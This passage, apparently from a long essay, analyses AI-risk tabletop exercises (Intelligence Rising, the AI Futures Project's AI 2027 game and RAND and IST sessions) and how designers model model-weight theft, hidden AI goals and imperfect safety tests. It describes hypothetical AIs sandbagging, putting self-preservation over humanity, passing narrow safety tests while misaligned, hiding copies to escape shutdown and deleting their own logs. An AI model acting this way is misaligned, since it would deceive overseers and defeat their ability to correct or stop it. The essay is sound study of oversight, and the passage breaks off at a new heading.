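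A theft on the last turn could also change the ending for everyone. Each team that builds the most advanced kind of AI rolls separately to find out whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. If only Alphabet has one, the chance of a good ending is 70 per cent. If China steals Alphabet's work and builds an equally safe system, the chance falls to 49 per cent, because both rolls must succeed.

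These findings rest mostly on what the three facilitators remembered. They had helped design the game, and they wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games. The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game but did so for only 17 of the 43. For about a quarter of the games, they could also consult a report they had written for a client. Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of the forms that facilitator had filled in, asked all three to list their answers to the same questions, and then helped them group the answers into themes. This is a sensible way to collect impressions, but it does not show how many thefts occurred per game or how often thefts failed.

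The three facilitators had also compared notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three strangers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and add that, as designers and facilitators, they pushed the stories in particular directions. Because players came to the game largely by word of mouth, many belonged to groups already interested in AI risk. They may know better than most people what a laboratory would want to protect, but they also arrive expecting a race.

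### A China team that played in secret from the start

In one online game, the player running China, who had played before, decided in the first round to build up cyber power through secret actions because these would be hard to trace to China. China began with five points of cyber power and the United States with four. China rolled poorly in the first two rounds, but it had committed so many resources that it still gained a strong advantage.

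Meanwhile, China was negotiating a treaty with the United States. Each government would stop research on new AI capabilities at its own country's company, and safety research would be public. In an early draft, China also promised not to hack anyone and to give up one point of cyber power. The Americans asked China's player to post a revised draft quickly, and the new version lacked that promise. No secret action was involved and anyone could read the text, but an American player missed the omission because they had to sign immediately, before the round ended.

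The Americans eventually realised that China was close to winning through cyber power. They agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons, which the treaty forbade. Alphabet's player went further and openly developed a technology one step short of artificial general intelligence. China responded with a military and cyber attack on Alphabet, and the treaty collapsed.

Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but did not properly understand how secret actions worked. The facilitator later thought that Alphabet could plausibly have hidden the project, and that a dice roll should have decided whether it stayed secret, but by then Alphabet had already allocated its talent in the open. The player's misunderstanding could have led an observer to conclude that a company in a race would break a treaty in full view of its rivals. Designers can reduce this risk by having every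 team make one trivial secret move in a practice round.

The outcome is weak evidence about how the real Chinese government would behave. The player asked to play China because the other participants seemed likely to be kind and cooperative, and planned to exploit this. The player also had the advantage of knowing the game, and admitted that this was a little unfair. The secrecy only partly worked, because the Americans saw China's lead in time to react, although they reacted badly.

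### Success, detection and attribution

If a facilitator resolves a theft with a single roll, where success means a clean getaway and failure means getting caught, a victim who hears nothing knows that any attempt worked. Real espionage leaves more doubt, because a thief can fail unnoticed or succeed and leave obvious traces. The facilitator therefore needs to determine separately whether the theft succeeded, whether the victim detected it, and whether the victim could attribute it to the team responsible.

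The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Intelligence Rising. Suppose that a theft has a 60 per cent chance of success and that the victim has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If the victim detects the attempt, it has a 50 per cent chance of identifying the thief. Multiplying these chances gives the results below.

| What happened | Chance | What the thief hears | What the victim hears |
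|---|---|---|---|
| The theft succeeded and the victim missed it | 42% | It has the files | Nothing |
| The theft succeeded and the victim noticed, but cannot tell who did it | 9% | It has the files | Somebody copied the files |
| The theft succeeded and the victim identified the thief | 9% | It has the files | Which team copied the files |
| The theft failed and the victim missed it | 28% | It got nothing | Nothing |
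| The theft failed and the victim noticed | 12% | It got nothing | Somebody tried; in half of these cases, which team |

In all of these cases, the other teams learn what happened only if the thief or the victim tells them. The thief should not automatically learn whether the victim noticed. A thief who believes the theft went undetected may try to steal more, and a victim who knows about the first attempt can prepare for the second. The victim may also want to keep a theft it detects secret to avoid alarming its investors or government.

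Under these numbers, the victim gets no alert in 70 per cent of attempts, so silence should not reassure it much. Suppose Alphabet thinks there is an even chance that China will try to steal from it this turn. It should then put the chance of a successful theft at 30 per cent, half of the 60 per cent success rate. If the turn passes without an alarm, that chance falls only to about 25 per cent. Alphabet would still be wise to use an action on security, but that would leave it only one other action that turn, and it also has a product to launch.

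A team that is targeted repeatedly may lose its files and not find out for several turns. If China tries three times, with the same independent chances each time, there is about a 94 per cent chance that at least one theft succeeds and a 34 per cent chance that Alphabet notices none of the attempts. There is therefore a 32 per cent chance that China has the files after three turns without Alphabet knowing. Alphabet may then learn of the theft only when China announces a system that resembles its own.

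Detection probably depends on whether the theft succeeds, although it is convenient to assume otherwise. A clumsy attempt is more likely both to fail and to set off an alarm. Suppose 60 per cent of attempts succeed, and the victim detects 20 per cent of successful thefts and 45 per cent of failed ones. It still detects 30 per cent overall, but 69 per cent of undetected attempts have succeeded, compared with 60 per cent if detection did not depend on success. A victim who knows that a rival has tried, but detects nothing, therefore has slightly more reason to worry. Success might instead make detection more likely in a very large theft, if copying so much data made the thief easier to notice. The facilitator can allow for either by choosing the chance of detection after seeing whether the theft worked.

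Every attribution in the table is also correct. A control cell could sometimes name the wrong team, or give the victim an intelligence report saying that the attack "resembles earlier Chinese operations" and let the victim decide how far to trust it. This would make false accusations possible, and a third team could try to cause one by disguising its own theft. The facilitator would also have to record what each team was led to believe, so that the debrief can separate it from what happened.

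### From theft in the game to theft in the world

Players in Intelligence Rising risk little by stealing, so frequent theft in the game is not by itself evidence that theft is frequent in the world. An attempt takes one action, and nobody faces prison or has to explain to a minister why an operation failed. With the illustrative chances above, an attempt has a 60 per cent chance of getting the files and only a 15 per cent chance of being identified. A team that cares only about its average result will be deterred only if the penalty for being identified is more than four times the gain from success. A penalty that takes effect on the following turn deters nobody on the last turn.

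The facilitator largely decides the size of the penalty and the odds of success. A facilitator who thinks that laboratories have poor security will tend to let thefts succeed, and players will steal more once they see that it works. The facilitator may then remember theft as common and feel that this confirms the original opinion. The rules also encourage theft, because every team's sheet shows a cyber power score and teams can use it to win.

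Some features of the game could also make theft rarer than it is in reality. A real intelligence service does not have to stop spying for two years because its government wants to pass a law and sign a treaty. It can run many operations at once, against many companies, with dedicated staff. The number of thefts in a game could therefore be higher or lower than the number in the world.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the game's designers, argue that having experts among the players in nearly all the games made the actions and stories more realistic. They also cite a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues on securing model weights as an example of recent concern about the theft of weights, and add that thieves might also want a laboratory's data, its algorithmic secrets (the methods that make training work better or cost less) or other confidential information. This supports letting players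 attempt theft, but not any particular success rate, such as 70 or 26 per cent.

Their better argument is that a country that is good at hacking but behind in AI has an obvious motive to steal from the leader, and that this motive grows stronger as the leader approaches a system that could settle the race. That motive does not depend on how the facilitator scores the dice, as long as theft has a reasonable chance of working. The argument fits the late game, where the most damaging thefts occurred when one side led in cyber power and the other in research.

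Any of this is difficult to check against real cases because of the same uncertainty that the game tries to reproduce. A facilitator can count every theft, but real victims can report only those they detect. With the illustrative chances, victims would notice 18 of every 60 successful thefts and identify the thief in 9, and some would not report even the thefts they noticed. A short list of known thefts from AI companies would therefore be consistent with either few thefts or many.

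The designers could test how much the result depends on the odds they chose by running the same opening with several groups under different rules for theft. Some groups would play with hacking that was reliable and used few resources. Others would have a 20 per cent chance of success, a 60 per cent chance of detection, and a serious penalty if the victim identified them. If teams that were behind still stole from the leader under the harsher rules, the motive would look strong enough for the result to hold even if the designers had guessed the odds wrong. If theft nearly disappeared, its frequency in the first 43 games would mostly reflect how easy the facilitators had made it.

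## The AI Futures Project exercise: hiding the model's true goals

In Intelligence Rising, a team that has built its most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the AI's goals are set at the start, and a player takes the role of the AI and pursues them for the rest of the session. An AI is aligned if its goals are the ones its developer intended, and misaligned otherwise.

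The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. According to its *About Us* page, the project has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. *AI 2027*, the project's story about the rapid development of superhuman AI, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The story has two endings, one disastrous for humanity and one more hopeful.

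### A session at one table

The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027 in the story, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project starts there because it considers this the last moment in the story that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves.

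*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a newer version that starts in January 2028 with an AI that can work like a remote employee. Players represent the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs, and the leading AI company, whose executives and safety team are separate roles. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. A group in Munich instead planned ten-minute turns covering one month each.

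The AI becomes more capable every round, including at training its successors, but the person playing it does not. Steven Adler, the AI researcher who narrates *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, expected his plans to be worse than anything a real superintelligence would devise. If the humans defeat the AI, they may only have outwitted another player. The exercise is better suited to studying how people treat an AI whose goals they don't know, since that doesn't require the AI player to plan as well as a superintelligence.

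### Who knows what the AI wants

Adler rolled dice to determine his AI's values. In another session, the AI player drew from a set of aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. The AI Futures Project confirms that the AI sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned, but its page about the exercise does not give the odds, which probably vary. One group chose what a player called an optimistic mix, in which the AI's goal was to behave as its developer intended, but it also tended to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it.

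The AI player has to know the result to act on it. The project does not state on that page whether anyone else knows it, and Adler describes the roll without mentioning whether the others at the table saw it. In at least one session, they apparently did not know the result. According to a story that circulates among players, an aligned American AI kept announcing that it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The other players on the Western side were horrified because they took this as proof of misalignment. After the game, the AI player explained that they had been aiming for a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI.

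Neither the project nor the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance specifies whether players may talk in private or give the facilitator secret written moves. An AI player can't discuss an escape plan aloud with a dozen people within earshot. In a session in Washington, the players shut down every AI in the world after one openly went rogue, but by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. This suggests the AI could take some actions in secret, although the facilitator may have decided that a slow shutdown would let a copy escape.

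The published descriptions also leave open whether the facilitator knows the AI's goals, but the exercise would be hard to run if the facilitator didn't. If the safety team tests the model, a facilitator who doesn't know the goals must either invent a result or let the AI player choose one. Anyone who adopts the format should therefore decide before play who sees the draw, how players submit secret actions, and who determines test results.

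### Two sessions with misaligned AIs

Adler's roll went badly for the humans. His AI would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose, though it was not evil. An AI like this may behave like an aligned one until somebody threatens to replace it or switch it off, so months of good work would do little to reassure its developer.

Another session used a scenario called "Optimal China", in which the Chinese government was competent, deeply worried about AI, and unwilling to accept either a catastrophe or American dominance. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act. The AI wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The laboratories' safety tests mainly checked for flagrantly bad actions, which this AI would not have taken, so the tests missed its misalignment. The AIs won easily.

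The test results in that session were accurate but limited. The laboratories wrongly concluded that an AI which avoids flagrant harm must have the goals they intended. A control cell can therefore mislead a team using only accurate reports if the team asks too narrow a question. This is a useful way to introduce error because the players can work out at the debrief which question they should have asked.

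The tests were only one cause of the defeat. The scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, and China had too little computing power and international influence to push the United States into a treaty. In an earlier session where a competent American government led an international pause, the humans won easily. The AIs were also very persuasive. They advised all the important people and exploited any conflict between them. One player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as they are in these exercises.

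The AI's goals in "Optimal China" were too complicated for a card marked "aligned" or "misaligned". One goal was to follow OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. As the players interpreted them, the AI put principles such as human rights ahead of its operator's instructions. Copies with different instructions often came into conflict, and during a power struggle at one laboratory it mattered who was physically at the computers writing the instructions. Another risk was that an AI that obeyed its rules could persuade people to rewrite them to suit it.

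A designer who wants this kind of detail could write a few lines about the AI's goals, what it refuses to do, and what it does when those conflict. The facilitator can then work out how the AI would respond to a test nobody anticipated. A facilitator told only that the AI is "misaligned" would have to decide on the spot what kind of misalignment it was, and might choose a different kind in the next round.

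Players can't reliably infer the AI's goals from its behaviour either. In one session, all the AIs were misaligned and refused to build much more capable successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, an AI that shared its developer's stated aims refused to help build more capable AI because players representing the Trump administration had taken over the company and it did not trust them. It would resume only when people it trusted were in charge, but was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. A safety team that saw only the refusal could have misjudged the AI's goals in either session.

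### A test that is sometimes wrong

Without any evidence about the AI's disposition, the human players can only guess, but telling them the disposition would end their uncertainty. Designers therefore usually give them a test that is informative but sometimes wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is misaligned in half of all sessions. The laboratory has a test that flags 40 per cent of misaligned models and, by mistake, 10 per cent of aligned ones. On average, 100 sessions would go like this:

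| The AI's disposition | Test flags the model | Test finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Aligned | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The test finds nothing in 75 sessions (third column). The AI is misaligned in 30 of them, so a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 50 to 40 per cent. The test flags the model in the other 25 sessions. The AI is misaligned in 20 of those, so a flag raises the probability to 80 per cent. A flag changes the estimate much more than a clean result because the test rarely flags an aligned model but misses most misaligned ones.

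Suppose that the company's chief executive would release the model if the risk of misalignment were below 45 per cent, while the head of safety would insist on less than 20. Neither would release it before the test or after a flag. After a clean result, both read the same report and put the risk at 40 per cent, so the chief executive wants to go ahead and the head of safety objects. The organisers can expect this argument in 75 of every 100 sessions, and in 30 of those 75 the chief executive is about to release a misaligned model.

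With a test that is always right, players would know for certain whether the model is aligned. The chief executive and the head of safety would agree in every session to release it only if it was aligned, and the government wouldn't have to decide how far to trust the company. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the developer learns that its model is misaligned and shuts it down. Players who learned this in the first round of the exercise would have much less to do for the remaining three hours.

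A perfect test ends the crisis only if it comes early enough and everyone who has a copy of the model believes the result. In the Washington session, the AI's behaviour left no doubt that it was dangerous, but the players still took several simulated months to shut everything down. At the end, they largely agreed that the copy in hiding would outmanoeuvre them. An exercise about how to carry out a shutdown could therefore reveal the AI's disposition at the start and still be difficult. Organisers need to keep the disposition secret when they want to find out whether anybody would order the shutdown.

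### Repeated tests and noisy warnings

A sensible safety team will ask to run the test again. If each test has an independent chance of catching the problem, a second clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 40 to 31 per cent, and a fourth lowers it to about 17, which would satisfy even the head of safety. But a misaligned model that passes once might pass every time because the test looks for the wrong thing, as the laboratories' tests did in "Optimal China". The probability would then stay at 40 per cent after any number of clean results.

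The laboratory would see four clean reports in either case, so the control cell has to decide before play whether the test misses models at random or always misses the same kind. If it makes a new roll for each test, players will learn that they can become certain by repeating the test, which is a dangerous lesson if real tests share blind spots. It might be better if repeating a test helped a little, while developing a different kind of test helped more but took a whole round.

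Correct evidence can also fail to persuade anyone. In a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a player described a tabletop exercise in which the company's leaders released models without testing them in order to stay competitive. The players knew that they had at least partly failed to align the AI, "but demos were dominated by noise". They eventually destroyed one laboratory and took over half of another's safety team. The player thought that this had eased the race and alerted people, but too late, because by then humans contributed little to safety research. It is not clear whether this was the AI Futures Project's exercise, but the account shows that players can believe a model is dangerous for several rounds and still find it hard to act.

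Evidence can come from incidents as well as tests. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, an AI Futures Project scenario about rival AIs, describes a company called NeuroMorph that withdraws a model after news of deaths spreads. Its safety team then finds that the incident was not isolated. Congress also orders AI companies to give the Department of Energy their models for national security evaluations. A control cell could divide evidence in the same way. The press would know about the deaths, the safety team would know about the pattern, and the government would have its own test results. Each would have a reason to suspect the model, but none of them would have seen the sheet that states its true goals.

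### Who should keep the secret

The AI player is the obvious person to know the AI's goals, because someone who knows them can make plans that last several rounds, notice opportunities that the designer never thought of, and decide whom to befriend. A facilitator who is also playing the rest of the world would have little time for this. The drawback is that the other players, who are trying to guess the goals, may watch the AI player's face when somebody suggests a shutdown, and a real laboratory would not have that evidence. If the AI player also decides what the tests find, the results will depend on how clever or theatrical that person is rather than on the 40 per cent in the table.

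The control cell could instead keep the AI's true goals secret and give the AI player instructions each round without explaining their overall purpose. The best reason to do this is consistency, because tests, accidents and leaked documents must all reflect the same underlying disposition, and a facilitator who knows it can produce them at the intended rates. The exercise can also include an AI that does not understand its own goals, so a player who sincerely promises that the AI is safe can be wrong. But the AI player becomes something of a messenger, and the facilitator gains influence because every ruling about the AI comes from someone who knows how the story is likely to end.

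If nobody knows the disposition until late in play, nobody can give it away, and the facilitator can't favour one side, even unconsciously, when ruling on a test. With the numbers above, the facilitator would give each first test a 25 per cent chance of flagging the model, and later roll for the disposition at 80 per cent if the test had flagged it or 40 per cent if it had not. But everything the AI does before the roll has to make sense for both an aligned and a misaligned model. That is manageable if the AI has been answering questions in a laboratory for two rounds, but hardly possible if a player has spent those rounds making alliances.

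For an exercise like the AI Futures Project's, where the AI negotiates and schemes throughout, it seems best for both the AI player and the facilitator to know the AI's true goals. The AI player would choose what the AI does, and the facilitator would roll for the tests in private. Leaving the goals undecided suits a shorter exercise with no AI player, particularly one that ends with a decision on whether to release the model.

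Some exercises don't need hidden goals for the AI. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged and then adapted it. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played governments, AI laboratories, farming companies, campaigners, funders and the media over four rounds. The organisers wanted to find out whether the movement's strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. Their account doesn't mention hidden goals for the AI, but the players did have to deal with the threat of war and an American ban on cultivated meat.

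### Players who already suspect the AI

An invitation to an AI crisis exercise makes some players suspicious of the AI, and preparing for the exercise can add to this. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance recommends *AI 2027* as background reading, so players who prepare will have just read a story in which a misaligned AI can bring disaster. If they are cautious about the model, their caution may come only from that reading.

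Their suspicion also makes the evidence less useful. If a player begins 90 per cent sure that the AI is misaligned, when the true odds are even, a clean result from the same test as before lowers this only to 86 per cent, and a flag raises it to 97. The head of safety and the chief executive in the earlier example would both refuse to release the model whatever the test found, so they would have no reason to run it. The organisers might then report that the players neglected testing, when the players skipped it because they had made up their minds before the exercise began.

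The usual reply is that the draw includes aligned goals, so a player who always assumes the worst will sometimes shut down a trustworthy system. This is a good reply if players believe it and the mistake hurts them in the game. With a stolen copy already running in China, stopping an aligned American model could give a rival the lead, and the facilitator can make sure that it does. The organisers could also announce the odds, so that everyone starts from 50 per cent. But real officials have no such number, and players who know it may treat the crisis as a probability calculation. Announcing that aligned goals are common, while keeping the exact odds secret, may be enough.

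The story about the sandbagging AI suggests that the draw alone does not change players' minds. The AI was aligned, but the other players assumed it was misaligned each time it held back. However, an AI that announces it is sandbagging would alarm most people, and this is a second-hand account of a single session. To learn how common the problem is, organisers could ask every player to write down the probability of misalignment before the first round and again after each test. If the average starts near 90 per cent in sessions with even odds, the draw has not kept players unsure of the AI's goals.

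Even players who accept the odds will pay unusual attention to the AI. In the week that a worrying test result arrives, a real chief executive might also have a lawsuit, a product launch and a shortage of chips to worry about. In the exercise, everyone knows that the test result is probably the important part. The draw can leave players unsure whether the AI is dangerous, but they will still look for danger, so the speed at which they notice a warning is probably closer to a real organisation's best than to its usual speed.

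## RAND and IST exercises: one room working from incomplete intelligence

Organisers can stop players from blaming the AI straight away by giving them other suspects. RAND does this in its Robot Insurgency scenario, which opens with a cyberattack of unknown origin. As in other exercises in RAND's Day After AGI series, all the players sit on one committee, and nobody plays an AI or a rival with secrets to keep.

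### A cyberattack with several suspects

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in total. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions that require no preparation. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the heads of the main security departments meet to advise the President. At the start of each of the two turns, an expert briefs the committee and takes questions.

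In the first turn, somebody has attacked autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. An invented intelligence assessment mentions similar attacks worldwide, but the players hear nothing definite about who is responsible. All four groups tried to work it out, because each suspect called for a different response:

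| Suspect | Response that players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Close partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help in closing networks, so a wrong guess about the attacker might rule out the right response. Players therefore also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centres. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive and preventive action. The format may have added to this, since people who know an exercise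 has a second turn will expect something worse to happen in it.

The second turn is set a week later. The expert confirms that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Players now wanted to know who had built or owned the agents, whether the attack was an accident, and how an AI like this might think. All four groups wanted to strike back, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. But without knowing the agents' motives, they had little basis for predicting how the agents would react. One group pointed out that an AI that had spread this far had probably compromised telecommunications too. If so, the committee could not fully trust its intelligence,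 which would arrive over the same networks.

Smith and colleagues do not say whether the organisers had settled who built the agents or why. The organisers may not need an answer for a session that ends after two turns, but without one the expert could easily contradict himself if two players ask related questions twenty minutes apart.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so the confirmation about the AI agents arrives a week later whether the committee prepared for war with China or waited for better evidence. At the end, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first decisions, but by then they know the answer. If players wrote down before the second briefing how likely they thought each suspect was, as Bloomfield recommended for political games, the organisers could see how far the evidence had misled them.

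### Other kinds of doubt in the RAND series

RAND ran 52 games across nine scenarios, including Robot Insurgency, in about a year, according to Girven, a RAND researcher. All nine scenarios use a platform called Infinite Potential, which is why several of the reports share that title. A later synthesis in the *Infinite Potential* series covers 26 games about losing control of AI, including scenarios named Cyber Surprise and Remote Control. A name like Robot Insurgency reveals who is behind the crisis, so organisers who borrow a scenario should leave its name off the invitation.

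In the Societal Warfare games, players had to decide whether several events were connected. In the scenario, China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these seven games found that players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. Exercise designers can easily create this kind of doubt with accurate reports. A demonstration outside a data centre, a popular false story and a cut cable each have an ordinary explanation, and players may notice the pattern only when they read all three reports together.

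### European officials and a model their government had funded

RAND Europe developed a similar exercise with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of their country's Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure.

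The officials were more concerned about how dangerous the model was than about attribution, which was not among the six issues that dominated these discussions. They had no reliable way to assess the danger themselves and depended on the developer's voluntary, possibly biased risk assessments. They also had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

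The second turn introduced a rival open-weight model, which anyone could download and run on their own computers. It had the same capabilities as FlowGPT and few safeguards. In the first turn, the government could at least use its funding to press FlowGPT's developer for information. The government had no such leverage over the rival, and open-weight models are harder to monitor.

The officials debated whether to share threat intelligence only within a small group of trusted countries or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Sharing widely makes sense because criminals can use the same model against any country, and a government that does not know their methods cannot defend itself or help trace them. But a detailed warning can also teach a hostile government how to carry out the attack, and may reveal how the sender learned of it.

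No player represented an ally who might leak the warning or an adversary who might share warnings in return, so the exercise could not show which policy works better. Organisers could still give each choice a drawback. In the first briefing, officials could learn that their best information comes from an informer among the criminals, and that a broad warning would expose him. Officials who share widely would lose his reports in the second turn. Officials who share only with allies would keep his reports, but would read that attackers had closed a hospital in a country that never got the warning.

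Governments elsewhere have also rehearsed for AI-enabled attacks. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that US representatives considered in July 2026 how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis. *Govt steps up cyber defence against AI-enabled threats with sector-wide security exercises* (webindia123, 2026) reports that India's government held cyber security exercises across several industries. The more players are told in the first briefing, the less such exercises reveal about decisions under uncertainty. Players who hear at the outset that China is responsible, for example, never face the choice that troubled RAND's committees.

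### Ambiguous reports about a laboratory

In *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes its exercise at a symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Later reports added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and a possible Chinese discovery of artificial general intelligence.

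Each of these reports affects how players read the others. If a foreign intelligence service has interfered with the laboratory, what looks like a loss of control may be sabotage. If China has made a breakthrough, shutting down the American laboratory to investigate becomes riskier. So a committee can't wait until it is sure of one report before considering the next.

Some of IST's players represented US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, while others represented foreign actors, including China. This makes the supposed Chinese breakthrough difficult to stage, because the American players can reasonably doubt it but the Chinese government would know what its own researchers had found. The organisers have to brief the Chinese players privately or let them decide whether the discovery is real, and either way the exercise becomes partly a closed game. IST does not describe how it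 handled this.

One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that no plan existed for any of these events and that a comprehensive one seemed impossible. His remark shows how hard one person found the exercise, shortly after the hosts had presented their research on AI risks, but it is not evidence about what plans governments have.

One of the hosts later wrote a study with two colleagues on "indications and warning", the intelligence term for signs that a danger is approaching. Designers who need plausible early signs for a scenario could start with it (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026, *AI Loss of Control Risk*).

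### Writing an intelligence report

The control cell should begin with the ground truth and work out how much of it a particular source could have seen. The report then needs five things:

- The source, including how close it was to the events and whether it has a reason to shade the account.
- The date of the events as well as the date of the report, so that players can tell how old the news is.
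- The source's confidence in each claim. An analyst may be sure what happened and have no idea why.
- The rival explanations that the evidence allows.
- The further information that players can request, and how long it will take.

The following invented report fits three causes.

| Part | What the committee reads |
|---|---|
| Heading | EXERCISE. Report 1, Tuesday, 10:00 |
| Source | The security manager of an electricity company, by telephone. He has not seen the AI developer's records. |
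| Events | Between 02:14 and 02:51 today, an AI agent that schedules maintenance disconnected three substations. About 90,000 homes lost power. The commands carried a shift engineer's valid password. Eleven minutes of the agent's log are missing. |
| Confidence | High that the commands came through the agent. Low on the reason. |
| Explanations | The agent exceeded its instructions. A foreign intelligence service used a stolen password. An engineer made a mistake. |
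| On request | An interview with the engineer, this turn. A search for intruders or a rerun of the agent, next turn. |

If the agent misbehaved, it used a password it could reach and deleted part of its own log. If this was foreign sabotage, the intruders stole the password, sent commands through the agent and erased their traces. If it was operator error, the engineer ran a test on the live system, thinking it was a training copy, and the log has a gap because the software restarted. The missing minutes fit all three causes, even though they look like proof of guilt. A detail that fitted only one cause would end the argument in the first turn.

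The control cell chooses the true cause before play and prepares the answer to each request:

| Request | If the agent misbehaved | If it was foreign sabotage | If it was operator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview the engineer | He denies sending any commands | He denies sending any commands | He remembers running a test, but on the training copy |
| Search for intruders | Traces from last year, none from that night | Somebody logged in from abroad at 02:09 | Traces from last year, none from that night |
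| Rerun the agent 20 times under the same conditions | It disconnects substations in 3 reruns | It never does | It never does |

Each request can confirm or rule out one of the three causes. A committee that asks only about intruders and learns there were none that night can stop blaming a foreign government, but it still can't tell whether the agent or the engineer was at fault. If it has time for only one request, it has to decide which mistake would be worst. Players who already suspect China can cite the old traces of an intruder as support, and real investigations often turn up evidence like this.

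The answers can also be less reliable than they look. If an agent disconnects substations in 15 per cent of reruns, there is a 44 per cent chance that five reruns will show no disconnections (0.85⁵), but only about a 4 per cent chance that twenty will show none. A committee that demands an answer within the hour might therefore get five clean reruns from a faulty agent. The control cell can offer both the quick test and the slow one, and see whether anybody asks how many reruns the developer did.

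Players will also make requests that nobody foresaw. The expert needs to tell them whether nobody has looked, investigators looked and found nothing, or the answer will take a week, because "we don't know" could mean any of these.

Several reports can rest on the same piece of evidence. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* gives the example of three AI-written military briefings that seem to confirm one another but all derive from a single invented event. The same thing can happen in an exercise. Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent chance that China is responsible, and that an agency's verdict for or against China is right 70 per cent of the time. Three agencies that blame China independently raise the probability to 93 per cent, but if all three rely on the same intercepted message, it rises only to 70 per cent, as it would with one agency. A good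 follow-up question is therefore where each agency got its information, and the control cell should have the answer ready.

The Eurasia Review article is mainly about fictional reports that escape from exercises. That risk is a reason to print "EXERCISE" on every sheet. In November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was sent by mistake beyond the headquarters of NORAD, the North American air-defence command. American aircraft took off before checks showed, in less than six minutes, that the warning was false.

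### Comparing groups that read the same report

A facilitator, an expert and a note-taker can run a session like RAND's without carrying messages between rooms or tracking secret moves, so they can repeat it many times. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND sessions, with 119 participants, of Viral Uplift, a scenario about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Since each group starts with the same briefing, organisers can compare how the groups interpret it. But in a game with several active teams, the evidence soon depends on what the other teams have done.

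The makeup of the four Robot Insurgency groups varied, though. Nine of the twelve players in the third session were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth were current or former government officials. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between sessions. If those two groups had disagreed, the difference in players or the scenario changes could have been the reason.

Agreement between such different groups is more informative, but the scenario itself can produce it. All four groups wanted to know who was behind the attack, which is unsurprising because the organisers had withheld that information. The players also found that the best responses to different suspects conflicted, which is a more useful finding because they had to work through the options to discover it.

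Smith and colleagues suggest giving future groups the ability to identify an attacker quickly. Comparing them with groups that lack it would test whether better attribution changes decisions or only makes players more confident in what they already wanted to do. Even ten groups would permit only a rough comparison. Suppose five randomly chosen groups get quick attribution and four of them recommend cooperating with China, compared with one of the other five. If attribution made no difference, chance would still put at least four of the five cooperating groups among those with attribution about 10 per cent of the time.

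If a report fits three possible causes, the organisers can give every group the same first turn and vary the true cause in the second. Thirty groups could read about the substations, write down their suspicions and choose a response. The organisers would then tell them the cause, with ten groups assigned to each one. All thirty first turns would be comparable, and players who had heard about an earlier session could not assume that the AI was responsible again.

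### No opponent and no laboratory

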